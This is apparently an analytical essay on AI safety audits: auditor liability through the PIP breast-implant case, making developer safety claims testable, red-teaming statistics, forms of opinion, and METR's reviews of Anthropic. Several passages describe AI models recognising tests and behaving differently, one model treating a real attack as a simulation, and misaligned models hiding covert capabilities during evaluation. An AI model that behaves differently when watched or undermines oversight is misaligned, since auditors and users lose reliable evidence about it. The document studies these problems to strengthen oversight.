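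The French appeal judges called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. They found that such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The auditors could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen give a different account, in which PIP falsified invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look normal. If so, the anomaly would have been much harder to see.

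The May 2023 ruling made the finding of carelessness final but did not settle what TÜV owes. The appeal judges had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, although they had found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. The Cour de cassation quashed this part as contradictory and sent it to an appeal court in Lyon. The Lyon rulings could also be appealed, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two later rulings, from January and June 2024, in which French judges again accepted that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that could have revealed the defect.

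The sums are large for a certification business. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) describes awards to 13 women that averaged €16,555. At that rate, the 20,000 women in the second French case would receive about €331 million. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, a lawyer for victims put the possible total at €6 billion, assuming €15,000 for each of 400,000 women.

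### Applying these rules to an AI auditor

An auditor that tests safeguards against biological weapons should recognise that its work protects strangers. An auditor that only checks whether the developer published its documents on time has a better argument that it took on no responsibility for anyone's safety. The auditor cannot make the commuter accept a cap on its liability, but it can limit what it agrees to do. If it agreed to test only text conversations and the criminal got help by uploading images, it probably owes her nothing for missing that flaw.

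Whether the audit increased the risk depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have released the same AI model on the same day with the same safeguards, the careless audit put the commuter in no more danger, unless a court follows *Hempstead*. This could easily happen under the Illinois Act, because the audit is yearly and developers don't have to wait for it. Her case is stronger if the developer dropped a plan to add a second filter after a clean report, or if the auditor's report accidentally revealed a way around the safeguards.

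The commuter could instead show that the developer relied on the audit in place of its own care. A developer that keeps 12 people attacking its own safeguards, and treats the auditor as an extra check, has not relied on the audit in this way. If it disbands the team because "the auditors cover that now", an email saying so could be the most important document in the case. The commuter would still need to show that the team would probably have found the flaw. An auditor can reduce its risk of liability by requiring the developer to promise to continue its own testing, and then checking that it does.

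It would be harder to argue that the auditor had taken over the developer's duty to the public, because the auditor evaluates the developer's precautions rather than taking them itself. A firm that runs all of a developer's pre-release tests, or watches for misuse on its behalf, comes much closer to taking over that duty. The Illinois requirement to have an audit may not help the commuter here. In *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, the judges held that a state agency owed its statutory duty to investigate child abuse reports to the public at large and not to individuals. A court could easily take the same view of a law that only the attorney general can enforce.

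Even if the auditor owed the commuter a duty, she would have to prove that it was careless, and the French rulings suggest where she could look for evidence. Suppose a developer says that its staff read every conversation its filters flag as dangerous. The auditor sees that the filters flag 100,000 conversations a month and that the developer employs two reviewers. Each would have to read 50,000 conversations a month, which is impossible. An auditor that had both numbers and asked no questions would be in a similar position to TÜV.

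A developer could tighten its filters while the auditor is testing and loosen them afterwards, much as PIP used to hide the gel before audits. The auditor can guard against this by repeating some tests later through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013* (2013) dealt with unannounced audits of medical device makers. TÜV-Verband, the trade association for TÜV companies, now warns in *Medizinprodukte* that an EU reform would largely abolish unannounced audits. Its members sell these audits, but PIP is a good example of why they are useful.

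### When a criminal causes the harm

The auditor would probably argue that the criminal caused the commuter's illness, not the audit. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts now tend to let a third party's misuse break the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Experts and developers have warned publicly about serious misuse, so developers will struggle to call it unforeseeable. An auditor hired to test for exactly that misuse would find this even harder. The Illinois Supreme Court also drew on the *Nelson* principle in a later case where the harm came from a crime, which involved a security firm that guarded a housing authority's buildings.

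But foreseeability may not be enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought liability would be bad for society, and that different states could treat AI developers differently. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, prefer a comparison with nuclear power. They say that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if security is inadequate, and they want AI companies to be responsible for misuse on the same principle. This is a good argument for holding developers liable, because they control the safeguards, but a weaker one for holding auditors liable, because they can only report that the safeguards don't work.

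Proving what would have happened after a careful audit may be a bigger obstacle. The commuter generally has to show that a careful audit would more likely than not have prevented her injury. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful auditor had an 80% chance of finding the flaw, the developer then had a 60% chance of fixing it in time, and the fix had a 90% chance of stopping the criminal. The chance that a careful audit would have protected her is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 43%, so her claim fails. The 90% figure could be much lower if the criminal could have used a different AI model.

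She may also never learn that an AI model was involved, or which one, whereas the women in the PIP cases knew who had made their implants or could find out.

### Auditors who report and auditors who approve

If the developer legally needs the auditor's approval before release, the commuter no longer has to prove that the developer would have acted on a bad report. In the example above, the 60% figure becomes 100% and the overall chance rises to 72%, so the auditor is now liable for the same carelessness. It is also easier to argue that the audit increased the risk, because the AI model could not have reached the criminal without the auditor's approval.

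TÜV and the inspector in *Perrett* both had this kind of power. The surveyor in *Marc Rich* also had it in practice, but no duty was found, so power over release does not always create one. It mostly strengthens a claim that has other support, such as a personal injury and an inspection meant to prevent such injuries.

No American arrangement of 2026 gives an auditor a veto over release. Even the FRONTIER Act would leave the power to suspend an AI model with the government, and its immunity for licensed verification organizations would block most claims like the commuter's anyway. But a developer could give an outside auditor a veto by promising in its safety framework not to release a new AI model without the auditor's approval. Because the Illinois Act requires large developers to follow their frameworks, that auditor would have much the same power as TÜV, though its fee might not reflect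 this.

### Whether bystanders should be able to sue auditors

The best argument for letting bystanders sue auditors is that the developer may be unable to pay. PIP's victims turned to TÜV because PIP was insolvent. A small AI developer could also become insolvent after one serious incident. Bystanders also have no other influence over the auditor. Unlike a bank, the commuter cannot ask for better tests, and the developer that pays for the audit may prefer less demanding ones. The possibility of a lawsuit gives the auditor a financial reason to consider her.

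TÜV's lawyer suggested that the company had become a scapegoat because it could pay, Euronews (2021) reported. French criminal judges had found that TÜV was a victim of PIP's fraud. An auditor can be both deceived and careless, but TÜV's objection has some force when the auditor's mistake was small and the developer's was large. Wide liability could also leave the public less safe if AI auditors responded by refusing to test the most dangerous capabilities, or by narrowing their work until it provided little evidence about safety.

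Auditors also could not pay for a catastrophe. If an attack causes $10 billion of harm and the auditor has $50 million in assets and insurance, that money would cover 0.5% of the loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly argue that the threat of damages cannot give developers a financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds what they can pay. They consider tort law a useful supplement to regulation but not a substitute for it.

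Alternatively, the commuter could sue the developer, which could then claim against the auditor under their contract. This gives the auditor some reason to take care without exposing it to thousands of separate lawsuits. But it fails if the developer is insolvent or the contract caps the auditor's liability at a very low amount, and a developer that misled its auditor would have little chance of recovering anything.

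The case for direct claims therefore seems strongest against an auditor that gave the approval needed for release, or that saw a clear warning sign and ignored it. It is much weaker against an auditor that only reported its findings, withheld none from the developer, and missed a flaw that the developer's staff also missed.

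## Turning a safety claim into something an auditor can test

To decide whether an auditor was careless, a court first has to know what the auditor agreed to check. In a financial model audit, the project's contracts and the rules of arithmetic determine most of what the auditor has to check. A claim about an AI model's safety is rarely testable as stated, so the developer and the auditor have to agree on a testable version before the audit starts.

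A hypothetical company, Developer D, claims that its safeguards stop its AI model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and it wants Auditor A's opinion on that claim. A hospital or a bank can understand the claim at once, but A could never confirm it, because it covers everyone who might ask for help and every way they might ask.

### Five kinds of claim

D could make several other claims about the same safeguards, but they need different evidence. No evidence available today would settle the claim about catastrophic risk.

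| Kind of claim | How D might put it | Evidence an auditor could use |
|---|---|---|
| A test took place as described | "In September we made 5,000 attempts to get past our filter and graded them by the published method" | Test logs, grading code, a repeat of some attempts |
| The developer followed its safety framework | "We completed every test our framework requires before release" | The framework in force that day, dated records of each step |
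| A control worked throughout a period | "Our biological filter ran on all traffic from January to June" | Settings and logs for every route to the AI model |
| A rate is below a bound | "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts of the listed kinds succeed" | A large sample of attempts, a fixed definition of success |
| Catastrophic risk is low | "Our AI model is unlikely to contribute to a biological attack" | Only the developer's argument and the support for its assumptions |

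Anthropic published an example of each kind in 2026, several of them in corrections to its own statements. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards, so the errors are not evidence that Anthropic is less careful than other developers.

Claims about how a test was run are the easiest to check. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026) described a change in how the BenchCAD benchmark was graded, but Anthropic admitted in June that the published scores came from runs without it. An auditor with the grading code and the logs could have found the mistake. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) was more important. It clarified that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, had covered one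 key component of the company's monitoring system, not all of it.

A developer's claim that it followed a framework can be nearly as easy to check, if the framework's promise is specific. Anthropic wrote its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to meet an earlier commitment, and anyone can confirm that the report exists. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic says it has worked with outside organisations, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, to test its models. An auditor could confirm this from contracts and correspondence, but the claim would be true whether there had been one brief test or fifty thorough ones.

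It is much harder to show that a control worked throughout a period. In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing AI models with filters that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which outside contractors used. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. An auditor who sent test requests through an ordinary customer account every week might have seen the filters work every time. The auditor would not have found the gap in the logs either, because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. The auditor would have needed a list of every route to the AI model, and Anthropic had missed this one in its February risk assessment.

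Anthropic then tried to measure how much misuse the gap had allowed. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the users had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

To turn that result into an upper bound, an auditor would need to know how often the search misses a harmful conversation. At 95% confidence, it could have missed up to four if it catches half of them, and up to 28 if it catches one in ten. Staff also read only 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, although Anthropic admits that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its contractors.

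Claims that catastrophic risk is low are the hardest to test. In the sabotage report, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web adds that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that senior staff had argued on both sides. The Mythos 5 system card gave the rating as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body until Anthropic corrected the summary. An auditor could have spotted the mismatch but had no measurement to show which rating was right.

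### Whether the criteria are suitable

An auditor needs suitable criteria before it accepts the work. The IAASB's ISAE 3000 sets five tests of suitability, and the table applies them to two standards from the 2026 laws and bills. The first is whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its safety framework. The second, from the federal FRONTIER Act bill, is whether an AI model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

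| Test | "Substantially complied" | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the result helps readers decide | Helps a regulator, less so a hospital | Yes, for decisions about release |
| Completeness: nothing is missing that would change those decisions | Depends on what the developer put in its framework | No, because many smaller harms do not count |
| Reliability: different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results | Only if someone defines "substantially" | No |
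| Neutrality: the result is free from bias | Doubtful, because the developer writes the framework | Doubtful, because the developer has most of the information about benefits |
| Understandability: readers can understand the result | Yes, though some will mistake compliance for safety | Yes, though some will take "acceptable" to mean "unlikely" |

A developer and its auditor could fix the first standard. Suppose D's framework contains 50 commitments and D keeps 49 of them. Most auditors would say that D had substantially complied if its one failure was publishing a document two days late, but they should not say so if D forgot to switch on the biological filter. D and A could list the commitments before the work starts and agree which failures would be serious enough to change the conclusion, such as any gap of more than an hour in the filter's operation. A second auditor with the same list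 would probably reach the same result.

Neutrality is harder to fix because a developer can change its framework. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. An auditor could therefore find that the company complied with the new wording, even though it might not have complied with the old.

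Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that developers sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but thinks they should need much stronger evidence to do so, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold. The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the government set minimum requirements for frameworks, and would make developers justify any material change within 30 days. In the meantime, an auditor can at least state which version of the framework applied on each date and report any change made during the period.

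The test of benefits against risk has deeper problems, starting with the bill's failure to define "benefits". Suppose D's AI model brings its users $5 billion of benefits a year, but they would lose only $200 million of that by switching to a rival's product. If the expected catastrophic harm is $1 billion a year, the AI model passes if "benefits" means the full $5 billion and fails if it means only the $200 million. The test also becomes easier to pass as an AI model becomes more popular, because one with $50 billion of benefits could pass with ten times the expected harm of one with $5 billion. A legislature might reasonably choose that rule, but a person who lives near a laboratory and never uses the product might not choose it.

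The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also counts only single incidents above a high threshold, so it would exclude a thousand separate incidents that each killed one person. The bill tells regulators to set minimum requirements for assessments, so they could settle some of these points, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

The IAASB presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless there are signs that they are not. An auditor who finds such signs cannot solve the problem by offering limited assurance, because a subject that is unfit for one level of assurance is unfit for the other. If the law requires the work anyway, the auditor may do it but must not claim that the report complies with ISAE 3000.

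### How accountants treat forecasts

Accountants report on some claims about the future. The standard for this, ISAE 3400, appears in the IAASB's *Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance, and Related Services* (2022). It covers financial forecasts, such as a company's expected revenue for next year, and projections, which show what would happen under hypothetical assumptions.

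The toll road company could have asked for such a report on the revenue it expected from 30,000 cars a day. The auditor would look at the evidence for that number, such as traffic counts and the company's record with earlier forecasts. If all was well, the report would make three statements:

- Nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest that the assumptions are not a reasonable basis for the forecast.
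- In the auditor's opinion, the company has properly prepared the forecast from those assumptions.
- Actual results are likely to differ from the forecast, perhaps materially.

The auditor gives only limited comfort on the assumptions, a firmer opinion on the calculation, and no opinion on whether the cars will come. The IAASB's reason is that evidence about the future is itself speculative. (An auditor who has unusually good evidence may give a positive opinion on the assumptions.)

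The auditor can still reject a bad forecast. It must refuse the work if the assumptions are clearly unrealistic. If a significant assumption is not a reasonable basis for the forecast, the auditor must give an adverse opinion or withdraw. It must also focus on the assumptions that affect the result most.

An AI developer's claim about catastrophic risk has the same structure. D might argue that the risk is low because its filter runs on all traffic, its staff would notice an attack in progress, and its AI model does not hide dangerous abilities during tests. A could examine whether each assumption is supported and whether the conclusion follows, without promising that no attack will happen. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rejected an argument in this way, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported a "very low" rating.

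Anthropic's August report relies heavily on the assumption that its AI models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. Mowshowitz notes that the company concedes many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were false. An auditor following ISAE 3400 would spend much of its time on that assumption and would insist that the developer tell readers how much depends on it.

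ISAE 3400 is the closest accounting precedent for a risk claim, because readers want to know about an outcome and the auditor can examine only the reasoning behind a prediction. But it was written for financial figures, and the IAASB excludes forecasts in general or narrative terms, though it says that many of the procedures may suit them. The more serious difference is that a company soon learns whether its revenue forecast was right, while a developer whose risk claims have looked correct for years may have been lucky. Ten years without a catastrophe are almost certain if the yearly chance of one is 1 in 10,000, but still about 90% likely if it is 1 in 100.

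### What 3,000 failed attacks can show

A can test a claim about a rate more directly. Suppose A makes 3,000 independent attempts to get help with a biological weapon from D's AI model, and all fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1%, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make 3,000 failures even less likely, so A can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

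The upper bound after *n* clean attempts is about 3 divided by *n*. The last column below shows how many successes that bound would allow in a billion comparable requests.

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound | Successes allowed per billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A million successes is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. The word "comparable" also matters, because most of a billion requests to D's AI model would be about homework or software. If only 1,000 of them were serious attempts to make a weapon, the same bound would allow about one success. A measured the safeguards but not the number of attackers, so an insurer cannot tell from its result which of these figures to use.

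The bound is also less reassuring when one person tries repeatedly. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless D notices and blocks them first.

Even the 0.1% figure depends on how A ran the test. If A wrote 30 requests and reworded each of them 100 times, the rewordings of each request may all succeed or fail together. A would then have only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound would be about 10%. If the graders recognise only half of the answers that would help someone make a weapon, the 0.1% bound doubles to 0.2%.

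Real attackers do not choose their methods at random. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to phrase a request, and one of them always gets past the safeguards. If A picks a method at random each time, it has a 5% chance of never trying that method in 3,000 attempts. An attacker can learn from each refusal, find the method that works and post it online. Everyone who copies it then succeeds every time, even though A's calculation was correct for the attempts it made.

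A's sample also contains only methods A thought of. If all its attempts were typed in English, A learns little from them about images, other languages or a request split across several conversations, and more attempts of the same kind would not help. Three million requests from customer accounts would not have exposed the gap in Anthropic's filters, because the gap affected only the human feedback platforms.

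### When an AI model recognises a test

The toll road's auditor could rely on a spreadsheet to give the same answer whether or not anyone was auditing it, but A cannot rely on an AI model in this way, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

In one example from cybersecurity, Claude Mythos 5 correctly worked out during an evaluation that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real. It then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation", according to Anthropic, as quoted in a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress. The model behaved worse because it treated a real situation as a test. For D's safeguards, the opposite effect is more worrying, since a model that refuses every request it recognises as a test might be more helpful to a real attacker.

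Suppose the developer's AI model recognises 90% of the auditor's 3,000 attempts as tests and always refuses those. Only the other 300 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises all 3,000, the auditor has learned nothing about its ordinary behaviour, and adding more attempts that the model also recognises would not help. The auditor does not know which case applies.

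Anthropic argued in August that when its AI models recognize a test, this only partly undermines its assessments of whether they are misaligned. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine the assessments quite a lot, and more so if a model is dangerously misaligned. This seems right, because a dangerously misaligned model would have the most reason to behave well during a test, which would make the evidence weakest in the case where readers most need it.

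The problem is probably smaller for D's filter than for the AI model itself, because a separate program that only checks conversations for dangerous biology has less opportunity to identify who is asking. A could therefore test the filter alone as well as the whole system, and give more weight to the filter's results.

A could also make its attempts look more like real ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. These cases could help an auditor write realistic requests, but they cannot supply a success rate because they are a selection from what the company detected. If disguised attempts succeed more often than obvious ones, A has good evidence that the AI model recognizes tests. If both succeed equally often, A still has to assume that the model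 did not recognize the disguised attempts as tests before ruling out test recognition.

### Rewriting D's claim

D could replace its original claim with this one:

> From 1 to 31 October 2026, the safeguards in Annex 1 ran on all traffic to version 4 of our AI model, including traffic from contractors and our own staff. That month, fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get the help listed in Annex 2 by the methods in Annex 3 succeeded.

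A can test the first sentence by listing every route to the AI model, then checking the settings and logs for each. It can test the second by drawing 3,000 attempts at random from the methods in Annex 3 and sending them through ordinary accounts. Annex 2 has to define success precisely, for example as specific help that is not publicly available. A single success would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%, so A could no longer support the claim, though it could support a weaker one of 1 in 500.

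D also needs its own grounds for the claim, because ISAE 3000 does not let a company treat the auditor's report as a substitute. D should not be the only one choosing the methods in Annex 3, since it could leave out the ones that work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria, not just validate those a company has selected.

Intended users must be able to see the criteria, but publishing the attack methods listed in Annex 3 would help attackers. The IAASB allows criteria that only some users can see, as long as the report warns other readers. An insurer might read the annex under a confidentiality agreement, while the public would see a claim about "listed methods" without the list.

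A could accept the new claim, but it omits much of what made the original attractive. D no longer claims that the safeguards stop anyone, only that they stopped nearly all attempts of certain kinds. The claim also covers only one month and one version. After the launch of Claude Fable 5, for instance, Anthropic retrained its biological filter to block far fewer harmless requests. The company checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful ones, but an auditor's tests of the old filter would not have covered it. Nor does the claim address how likely an attack is or how many people it might kill, which is what an insurer most needs to know.

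D could cover some of this in a separate forecast that states its assumptions, including that its AI model did not recognise A's tests. A could then report on the forecast in the way ISAE 3400 describes. Neither report would support D's original claim, so A should make D agree not to print that claim next to A's name.

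## Wording the opinion: assurance level, limits and expiry

Auditor A can now test Developer D's claim about its safeguards in October 2026. If A's work supports the whole claim, A gives an unmodified opinion, often called a clean one. Otherwise, A has to modify the opinion, and accountants have standard ways to do this.

### Clean, qualified, adverse or no opinion

Under ISAE 3000, the form of the opinion depends on whether the auditor found the claim to be wrong or could not determine whether it was right, and on how much of the claim the problem affects.

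| | Problem confined to part of the claim | Problem undermines the claim as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| A has evidence that the claim is materially wrong | Qualified opinion: the claim is fair "except for" this part | Adverse opinion: the claim is not fair |
| A cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: the claim is fair "except for the possible effects" of the gap | Disclaimer of opinion: A reaches no conclusion |

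If A discovers that the biological filter was off for contractors from 4 to 6 October, it would probably qualify its opinion. If the filter was off all month for half of D's customers, the opinion should be adverse. If D refuses to show A the logs for one minor route to the AI model, a qualified opinion may be enough, but if D refuses to show any logs, A has to disclaim or, where the law allows, withdraw. (A disclaimer of opinion is different from a disclaimer of responsibility, which auditors use to stop outsiders from suing them.) If D announces such a restriction before they sign the contract, and A expects it to lead to a disclaimer, A must turn the work down unless the law requires the audit.

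A developer with something to hide may prefer a disclaimer to an adverse opinion, because "we could not reach a conclusion" sounds much better than "the claim is false". A should therefore state exactly what D withheld and what reason D gave. An insurer can then judge for itself why D withheld the logs.

A clean opinion can also be given when the safeguards had a known fault. If D admits the contractor problem and changes its claim to "all traffic except contractor traffic from 4 to 6 October", the claim is true and A can give a clean opinion on it, even though the safeguards had the same fault under the original claim. Readers who skip the claim and look only for the word "qualified" would miss the fault.

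### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how deeply the auditor looked, which the form of the opinion does not show. The levels run from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checking that can withstand deception by the developer.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Could the developer deceive the auditor about something important? | Status |
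|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company supplies | Yes | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to non-public information | Less of what the company says | Yes | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Yes, though with more difficulty | Not yet feasible |
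| AAL-4 | The full range, continuously | Too little for a material deception to succeed | No | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are beyond current technical and organizational abilities, and they want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research and early trials. AAL-4 is so difficult because an auditor would have to establish that the model it tested is the one customers use, that nobody has edited the logs, and that no unlisted route to the model exists. Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms on which its filters were off, so even an honest developer may be unable to give an auditor a complete list of routes.

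Reasonable and limited assurance describe how confident the auditor is about a stated claim, however small, while the AALs describe how much of the company the auditor examined and how far it had to trust the company. The two scales therefore do not match one to one. An AAL-1 audit could give A reasonable assurance that D's filter was on in October. An AAL-2 audit of the entire company might support only limited assurance, or none, about whether D's AI models could cause a catastrophe.

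The two scales also treat deception differently. Under ISAE 3000, accountants must be sceptical but may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, even when they give reasonable assurance. An assessor who trusts documents in this way can be deceived, as the certifier TÜV Rheinland was by the makers of the PIP breast implants. Under AAL-4, the auditor could not assume that documents are genuine.

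More access also cannot make up for a missing method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has settled how to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could verify or falsify. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. This is a strong objection to an opinion that catastrophic risk is low, but a much weaker one to an opinion on whether a filter was switched on. Even an auditor with full access to D's offices would lack an agreed way to measure catastrophic risk.

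### How METR worded its reviews of Anthropic

METR does not use the accountants' forms of opinion, but it faced many of the same problems in its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, was low in July 2026. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight".

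Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the AI models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

If a review concludes that an AI model is safe because it is weak, that conclusion is useful only for a limited time, because each more capable successor makes it less relevant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same problem among its limitations, warning that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". It also acknowledges that Anthropic's AI models might recognize tests more often than the company believes. An insurer that learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic might rely on the old review to renew a policy for a new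 AI model, even though the review gave no support for doing so.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is fair, but it leaves out that the low-risk conclusion was a best guess and depended on weak capabilities. Most readers will read an opinion in a summary of about that length, so an auditor should put the main reason in the same sentence as the conclusion.

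"The risk is low" and "this report shows that the risk is low" are different claims, as an earlier METR review illustrates. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

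If an accountant had written up that review, an opinion on the risk itself might have been favourable, but an opinion on whether Anthropic's report supported its conclusion would have been adverse. Anyone quoting the review could choose the conclusion that suited them. The opinion should therefore identify the claim in the same sentence as the conclusion.

### What readers could not see

The October reviewers had read examples that Anthropic redacted from the public version of its report, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its AI models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because of the redactions, even a hospital that read the whole public report carefully would have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring.

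Anthropic made no redactions to the October review itself, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company's feedback led to only minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. But Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. A veto matters even when the developer doesn't use it on a particular review. If a developer commissions four reviews and blocks the most critical one, the other three can still truthfully be described as unredacted. Readers cannot correct for a review they don't know about, so an auditor should not sign a contract that gives the developer a veto.

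Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. The answer seems to depend heavily on the terms on which evaluators publish and on how much the company lets them see. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR had employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems by mid-October. The October reviewers started work before this change and did not have that access.

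METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its next assessment, shows that an evaluator can get better access while everybody else gets less evidence. The evaluators had extensive non-public data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have disagreed with METR if they had been able to see it.

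The publication terms usefully allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot check the missing evidence, but they can see which conclusions to treat with more caution. A should insist on the same disclosure right before it starts work, because D would have little reason to grant it after seeing a bad result.

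An opinion that covers several claims needs a separate conclusion for each. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A single overall grade would have hidden one of those findings.

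### When an opinion expires

METR's October review appeared 97 days after 15 July, the date Anthropic's report covers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in between, so a customer choosing that model in October could not find it in either document. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to list the conditions its findings depend on, and the findings to lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds.

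An opinion that a filter was on in October will always be true of October, but its value as evidence about the present expires. The auditor therefore has to name the version of the AI model, the safeguards and the period it examined, and then say how long a reader may reasonably assume that nothing important has changed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four developers, does the first part well, since it puts its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March, at the top of the summary.

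Developers have an interest in making a favourable finding last longer. In the 2025 report on sabotage that METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. A developer can reasonably make such a forecast if it gives its reasons. But an auditor cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so an opinion that extends to future versions needs the more cautious wording that accountants use for forecasts.

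A fixed expiry date is simple, but it often doesn't match when the opinion goes out of date. If A chooses 90 days and D replaces its filter after a week, readers would rely on an out-of-date opinion for 83 days. To avoid this, the opinion can list changes that end it early. A starting point for that list is the FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, which defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys an AI model that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Its examples are releasing the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), letting customers fine-tune it, and adding a new feature.

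That definition would not clearly cover everything that could make A's opinion misleading. D might retrain its filter to block fewer harmless requests, or give a new group of contractors access to the AI model. The safeguards can also become less effective even if D changes nothing, for example because someone posts a successful attack online. A's list should include all of these.

A list is of little use if nobody notices the changes. D can promise to report them, but it may not know about all of them, so A could also run automatic checks. Suppose the filter normally lets through 1% of dangerous requests, and A sends 100 such requests a day. If someone switches the filter off, all 100 get through and A knows within a day. If the filter gets slightly worse and lets through 3%, A would expect about three to get through each day instead of one, which on any single day could easily be chance.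 Over a week, A would expect about 21 instead of 7, which is very unlikely to be chance. These checks wouldn't reveal a new route that A didn't know about.

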